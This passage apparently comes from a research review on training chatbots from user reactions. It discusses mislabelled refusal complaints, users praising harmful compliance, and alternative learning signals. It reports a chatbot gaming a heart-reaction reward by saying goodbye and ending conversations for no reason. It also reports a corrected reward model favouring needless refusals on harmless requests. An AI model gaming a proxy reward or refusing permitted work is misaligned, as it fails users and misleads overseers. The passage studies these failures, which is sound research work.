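Small amounts of misleading feedback can do serious damage outside simulations too. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 labelled reactions from WildChat, after correcting 572 labels from cases where users complained that a chatbot had refused a harmful request. Without this correction, the model's score on a test of whether it prefers justified refusals fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent. The corrected labels made up only 0.3 percent of the data, but the errors in them all biased the model against justified refusals. The correction also lowered the model's score from 97.0 to 72.0 percent on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

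Liu and colleagues found that some real users praised chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. This praise differs from polite thanks after a failure because the user got what they wanted. A system that checks only whether approval is clear would accept it.

Han and colleagues provide the best evidence from live use. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards in training Meta's chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent when this reward had a small weight and by 28 percent when it had a larger one. But the chatbot's helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent with the small weight and 16 percent with the larger one. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end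 of a conversation. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

The heart reactions were clear and sincere, so a confidence threshold would not have removed them. The problem, as in the customer-service test, was that approval measured something other than success. Han and colleagues tried filtering out feedback that penalised justified refusals, but the filtering made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

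### Alternatives to refusing

A learner can also let the content of a reaction determine how much to change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each word in a model's answer before and after the model reads the user's next message. For word i, the training signal is:

log(probability after reading the message / probability before)

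If a user asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" become less likely, and training discourages them. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. This works like abstaining, but without a threshold.

The team trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 14,000 WildChat conversations. One set came from WildFeedback, which keeps only the roughly 3 percent of conversations that contain signs of feedback. The other was a random sample.

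| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (win rate) | 49.3% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| Precise instructions | 83.9% | 85.0% | 84.5% |
| Hard maths and coding prompts | 14.0% | 15.5% | 13.4% |

Filtering helped on all three tests, but the model still improved on two of them without it. This is some evidence that learning from users doesn't always require strict refusal. But the team trained on a fixed set of old conversations, so the results don't show what would happen if the model kept learning from its own mistakes. A user who thanks the model after it fails could still mislead it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell well-meant feedback from manipulation.

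Another option is to learn only when something needs to improve. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, train a tutor on simulated students' replies but skip any answer that seems to have satisfied the student. A tutor trained this way misses a correction when a student thanks it for a bad answer, but it doesn't learn to repeat the failure. The risk is instead that it learns from unjustified complaints, such as those about refusals.

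Kongsilp suggests relying more on what users do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. These actions can reveal failures that users could not see at first, and people are unlikely to return a product out of politeness. But such actions often come late, and behaviour can be ambiguous too. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studied mouse and eye movements as feedback on chatbot answers and found that they varied widely between users and depended strongly on answer length.
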